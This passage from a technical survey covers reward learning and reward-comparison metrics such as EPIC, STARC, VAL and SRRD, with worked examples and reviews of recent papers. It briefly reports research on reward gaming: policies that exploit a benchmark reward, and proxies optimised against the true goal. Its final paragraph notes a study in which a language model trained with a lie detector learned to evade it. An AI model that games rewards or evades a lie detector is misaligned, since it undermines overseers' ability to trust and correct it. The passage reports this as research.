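The set of interchangeable rewards depends on how much one knows about the environment. In *Calculus on MDPs* (August 2022), Jenner and colleagues strengthened Ng and colleagues' result about unknown dynamics by proving that shaping remains the only safe addition to a reward in many cases where one knows that some transitions are impossible, such as teleportation in a gridworld. The main condition is that if a state has two possible successors, different actions can lead to them. When all possible transitions have equal weight, their rule for picking one reward from each shaping class selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. For both the arrival reward and its shaped version, this gives −0.6 for A to A, 0.2 for A to B, −0.2 for B to A and 0.6 for B to B. Unlike EPIC and DARD, the rule never uses impossible transitions. The true reward could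 still be any other member of the class.

Later papers choose a single reward from the candidates in other ways. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for a sparse or otherwise simple reward among those that fit a demonstrator's behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes the average reward in each state in advance, which leaves exactly one candidate, and extends this approach to continuous actions.

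### Finite data, continuous spaces and imperfect people

The 2022 results assume unlimited data, finitely many states and actions, and a correct model of how people choose. Researchers have made good progress on relaxing the first two assumptions. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extended the identifiability results for noisily rational demonstrators to continuous states and actions. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they also proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their error measure discounts directions in which the data barely constrain the weights. The rate holds even if the demonstrator doesn't fit the model, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward, which may not be the true one.

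Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test by Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or a no. A data source fails the test even if the rewards consistent with its data would lead to nearly the same outcome. They instead calculate the largest loss each option could cause under any reward consistent with the data, and choose the option for which this loss is smallest.

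In their demonstration, a simulated person called Alice has preferences about objects on a three-lane road, and the algorithm estimates how much she prefers one driving policy to another. The true answer is 0.39. The reward functions consistent with six pieces of feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward function from the set could be wrong by 1.64. Using the midpoint therefore halves the maximum possible error, but the range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback is not enough to determine which policy Alice prefers.

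The model of human choice is a harder problem. Skalse and Abate asked how far people can depart from a model before the inferred reward misleads. If the reward only has to give the right optimal policy, the noisily rational model tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β. For example, if a person picks the better of two actions 73% of the time whether much or little is at stake, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality would infer equal stakes everywhere. It would find the best policy but could misjudge which of two flawed policies is worse. The model of an optimal demonstrator tolerates no departures.

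A related problem arises when the demonstrator is an AI system and the aim is to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer can see the agent's rewards but not its beliefs about cause and effect. They describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, and ask what it would choose if another drug held patients' blood pressure fixed. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has done so far but lead to opposite choices. In other cases the observer can rule out some choices from past behaviour, most often when the new situation resembles one common in the data.

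Researchers have also begun to infer rewards from language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's outputs before and after it was trained to be less toxic. The researchers inferred a probability distribution over rewards that could explain the difference, and measured ambiguity by the distribution's width. The distribution narrowed as they added data, and training the original model on the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as well as training on the true one. But they treated each output as a single step with no consequences, so the ambiguity from shaping and from changed dynamics can't arise. A narrow distribution also shows only that the data closely constrain the weights in their linear model, which may be the wrong kind of model.

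Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by giving extra weight to pairs of outputs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They require a wider gap in score within these pairs, and prove that this shrinks the set of possible rewards. But a smaller set is only better if it still contains the true reward or an equivalent one. Their method assumes that the trained model's output is the better one in every pair, and a pair where this is false could exclude the true reward.

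## STARC metrics and the responses to them, 2022 to 2026

EPIC and DARD remove shaping from a reward but not S'-redistribution, which also has no effect on how a reward ranks policies in a given environment. Jenner, Skalse and Gleave raised this problem in a 2022 workshop paper, *A general framework for reward function distances*. They called both distances ad hoc, warned that both can fail badly in some settings, and proposed a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case.

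STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which the three of them and three colleagues posted in September 2023, is a stricter class of metrics that excludes EPIC. It rests on an earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate, which states that two rewards in a fixed environment rank all policies the same way exactly when shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. If a distance is zero exactly when two rewards differ only by these changes, it is therefore zero exactly when their rankings agree.

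### Computing a STARC distance

Skalse and colleagues compute the distance in three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward, so that all rewards that differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution become identical.
2. Normalise the result by dividing it by its size, which removes differences of scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

STARC can measure size and distance with any norm, which is a rule for the overall size of a list of numbers. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, and the L1 norm is the sum of absolute values. STARC is a family of metrics that differ in their norms and method of canonicalisation.

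The most practical canonicalisation is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')].

S' is a next state drawn from the transition dynamics, and V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under a policy π. Any policy works as long as it is the same for every reward. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution. The two value terms remove shaping because a potential Φ lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), and the resulting changes in these terms cancel the shaping in the reward.

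In the two rooms, let π choose each action half the time. Under the arrival reward, both rooms have a value of 1. Under the shaped reward, A still has a value of 1, but B has a value of −9. VAL then transforms the shaped reward as follows:

| Step | Shaped reward | −V(s) | +γV(s') | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 6 | −1 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | −10 | +9 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
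| B to B | −4 | +9 | −4.5 | 0.5 |

The arrival reward gives the same results, and so does the button reward, since VAL never uses the reward for an impossible transition. All three become −0.5 for "go to A" and 0.5 for "go to B", so the distances between them are 0. The negated arrival reward has the opposite signs, so with L2 norms its distance from the other three is 2, the maximum.

### Bounds on regret from both sides

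A distance is useful if a small value means that optimising one reward instead of the other does little harm. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the second reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

J₁(π) is the expected return of π under the first reward. The left side is the return an agent loses under that reward by switching from π₁ to π₂, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst returns any policy can get. A distance is complete if, for some constant L above zero, every pair of rewards has a switch that does not lower return under the second reward but loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂) under the first. Soundness guarantees that a small distance allows only a small loss from such switches, while completeness guarantees that a large distance means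 at least one of them causes a large loss.

These definitions cover every pair of policies, while the original EPIC theorem covered only optimal ones. To see the difference, take a "movement" reward for the two rooms that pays 1 for each change of room and 0 for staying. Its STARC distance from the arrival reward is about 1.41. Starting in A, three plans earn the following returns:

| Plan | Arrival return | Movement return |
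|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay | 2 | 1 |
| Keep changing rooms | 1.33 | 2 |

An agent that fully optimises movement keeps changing rooms and loses a third of the available arrival return. Partial optimisation can lose more. Going to B and staying gives a movement return of 1. Leaving A only 40% of the time and always returning from B at once gives the same movement return, but an arrival return of 0.67. Switching from the first policy to the second would therefore lose two thirds of the range of arrival return without changing the movement return.

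All STARC metrics are sound and complete, and occupancy measures show why. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the agent takes each step, with later steps discounted. For the policy "go to B and stay", the step from A to B has weight 1 and the step from B to B has weight 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is also 1. The return is the sum of each step's weight times its reward, which is 1 + 1 = 2 under the arrival reward and 6 − 4 = 2 under the shaped reward.

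Every policy in the two rooms has an occupancy measure that is a mixture of those for the three plans in the table, so the occupancy measures form a triangle. Each reward has a direction across the triangle in which the return rises fastest. If two rewards have the same direction, they rank all policies alike. A STARC distance measures the angle between two rewards' directions, up to constant factors.

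The upper bound follows because if two normalised rewards never differ by more than δ on any step, each policy's returns under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy with at least as high a return under the second reward can therefore lose at most twice that under the first. For the lower bound, Skalse and colleagues find a line across the set of policies on which the second reward's return is constant. Unless the two rewards have the same direction, the first reward's return falls along this line, and it falls faster the wider the angle between them.

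They also proved that any other distance with both properties must lie between two fixed multiples of a STARC distance. Such a distance cannot, for example, be zero for two rewards whose STARC distance is positive. But the multiples depend on the environment and may be large, so two STARC metrics can still rank two learned rewards differently by closeness to the true one.

### Why EPIC fails the new test

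The STARC paper, which Gleave co-wrote, extends EPIC's regret bound to all pairs of policies but also proves that EPIC is unsound. These results are compatible because EPIC's bound grows with the size of the reward function, while soundness requires regret to be bounded relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. That range can be small even when the reward function is very large.

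Suppose the arrival reward and its negative both include a bonus of 100 for every failed action, where the agent ends up in the room it did not choose. Actions never fail, so no policy collects the bonus, and the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. With all eight triples equally likely, their EPIC distance is only 0.01, because the shared bonus dominates the correlation. An agent that optimises the wrong reward loses the full range of return, which is 2. EPIC's bound still holds because the L2 size of the reward is now about 200, which offsets the small distance. Raising the bonus to 1,000 would cut the distance to 0.001 and leave the loss at 2. The STARC distance is 2 in both cases.

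This example depends on coverage that includes impossible transitions. If the correlation used only possible transitions, the EPIC distance would be 1. Skalse and colleagues object that using different distributions for canonicalisation and correlation breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results. Their proof also applies when every transition is possible, because one can then raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another while keeping the average fixed.

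EPIC's main advantage is that it does not depend on the transition dynamics. After the rewiring that swaps the two actions, the STARC distance between the arrival and button rewards rises from 0 to 2, while the EPIC distance is 0.71 both before and after. Measuring the STARC distance only in the original building would have given no warning of this. Skalse and colleagues answer that one can use the dynamics of the environment the agent will face. That works if the new environment is known or can be sampled, but not if the change is unforeseen.

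EPIC is not an exact test of agreement across all environments either. For example, one reward could give 1 if the agent in A chooses "go to B" and gets there, 0.1 if it chooses "go to B" but stays in A, and 0 otherwise. A second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.1. Under any dynamics, both encourage the agent to choose "go to B" in A, so they always rank policies the same way, yet their EPIC distance is above zero.

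### Correlation with regret in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of comparing rewards, made by combining different canonicalisations, normalisations and distances. They measured how well each method's distances tracked regret, the loss from following the optimal policy for the wrong reward. The tests used 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions.

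| Method | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| VAL with L2 norms | 0.856 |
| VAL with L1 norms | 0.873 |

VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of normalisation and distance, and 8 of the 10 best methods used VAL. The choice of norms also mattered, as EPIC's canonicalisation fell to a correlation of 0.052 when paired with norms that consider only the largest value.

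The other two methods in the top ten used a version of VAL that removes shaping but not S'-redistribution. This version matched full VAL only with norms that weight each transition by its probability and so ignore impossible ones. Some of VAL's lead over EPIC may therefore come from ignoring impossible transitions. These were common in these environments, and EPIC, with its uniform coverage, gave them full weight. The rewards were random, and errors in a learned reward may follow a different pattern.

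The second experiment used Reacher, a robot arm task, where the researchers had to estimate VAL from samples. They made five rewards by hand, including the true one, and the table shows the estimated distance between the true reward and each of the other four.

| Reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
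| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negated true reward | 1.71 |

The order is as expected, but the first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues think the first estimate is too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards. It is a bigger problem for someone checking a single learned reward, who could not tell from a distance of 0.90 that the reward was equivalent to the true one. The regret bounds apply to the exact distance, so they are of little use for an estimate this far off.

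### The cost of value estimates

Nyanhongo and colleagues objected in 2025 that VAL brings back the kind of computation that direct comparison was meant to avoid. V^π is easy to calculate in a small environment, but a large one requires training a neural network to estimate it, which they argue can take about as much work as learning a policy.

The STARC paper had already partly answered this. VAL needs the value of only one fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, so it avoids a search for a good policy that might fail. The values can even come from a separate environment designed to make them easy to compute. But each reward needs its own estimate, so comparing 20 learned rewards with a true one would mean estimating 21 value functions. VAL therefore takes less computation than the rollout method but more than EPIC. Skalse and colleagues published no running times that would show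 how large these differences are.

Fixed data sets are a harder problem for VAL than the computation it requires. Nyanhongo and colleagues work with samples in which each reward is known only for the steps some agent took, such as records of hospital treatment. VAL needs the value of the same policy under every reward, and samples from agents that behave differently may not contain enough information to estimate it.

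Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), keeps EPIC's approach of averaging rewards. It starts with EPIC's four terms but takes the next states from steps in the data. This leaves some shaping behind, so SRRD adds four more terms to cancel it:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

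S₁ and S₂ are states that follow s' and s, respectively. S₃ is the starting state of any step in the data, and S₄ is a state that follows it. S₅ and S₆ are states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. Only the last two terms pair states that need not follow one another, and the data is always likely to contain some of the pairs they require.

Nyanhongo and colleagues used a small simulation to show how missing transitions, the problem SRRD addresses, affect canonicalisation. They set a reward of 1 for every step among eight states, added random shaping and canonicalised the reward for one step, then repeated this 1,000 times with new potentials. The result should always be about 0. EPIC's results were correct with complete data, but their standard deviation was 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were. DARD's and SRRD's results varied less.

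SRRD identified which agent a reward belonged to significantly more accurately than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of task and reward type, and significantly more accurately than DARD in 24. The largest gap was in a simulated drone battle, where SRRD correctly identified 78.3% of one type of learned reward, against 65.1% for DARD and 63.7% for EPIC. The tests did not include VAL, so they do not show that SRRD beats STARC. SRRD also removes only shaping, so it lacks STARC's guarantee that equivalent rewards are at distance zero.

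### What STARC has been used for

So far, STARC has been more useful for proving theorems than for checking learned rewards. Earlier work on wrong models of human choice could show only whether an inferred reward was equivalent to the true one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extended that work by using STARC to define a model as robust if the inferred reward is always within a chosen distance ε of the true one. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can still cause very large errors in the reward.

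Using the wrong discount factor is one such error. In the two-room example, the distance between the shaped reward and the arrival reward is 0 at γ = 0.5 but the maximum possible at γ = 0.7, where the shaping no longer cancels out and reverses the ranking of policies.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the angle between an imperfect reward and the true one to decide when an agent should stop optimising the imperfect one. Past some point, further training may raise the imperfect reward while lowering the true one. If the angle is known to be below some limit, a cautious rule can stop training before this happens. The rule prevented such a decline in every test, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a trustworthy limit on the angle, which is hard to get when the true reward is unknown.

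The theorems cover only a single agent with finitely many states and actions, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong. A user who only cares about the best policy might accept a reward that STARC would penalise for ranking bad policies wrongly. In a 2025 summary, Skalse wrote that STARC captures exactly what it means for two rewards to be similar, "at least for one informative way of formalising 'similarity'".

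The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC as the distance metrics for evaluating learned rewards, and recommends such metrics for data sets that include the true reward. Nobody seems to have published a STARC comparison of the reward models used to train language models, probably because there is no true reward for a good answer against which to compare them. The calculation could be simple. If a whole response counts as one action that ends the episode, VAL is the response's score minus the average score of responses to the same prompt.

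*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from a group at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, applies EPIC to reward functions written by language models. In the systems it examines, a model writes a reward function as code, then revises it based on how a trained agent behaves. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms, and the researchers cite EPIC distances as further evidence for this.

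The same work shows that a benchmark's own reward can be a bad standard. Of 67 policies trained for simulated humanoid robots, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. A learned reward at distance zero from that benchmark reward would have encouraged the same behaviour.

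FAR.AI, in its profile *Adam Gleave*, describes Gleave's research as moving from value learning and robustness to, more recently, detecting and eliminating hidden or deceptive behaviour in frontier models. STARC is the latest paper on comparing reward functions that the profile lists. The newer work still deals with what happens when a system optimises an imperfect signal. A 2025 study found that training a language model with a lie detector can make it more honest or better at evading the detector, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches.
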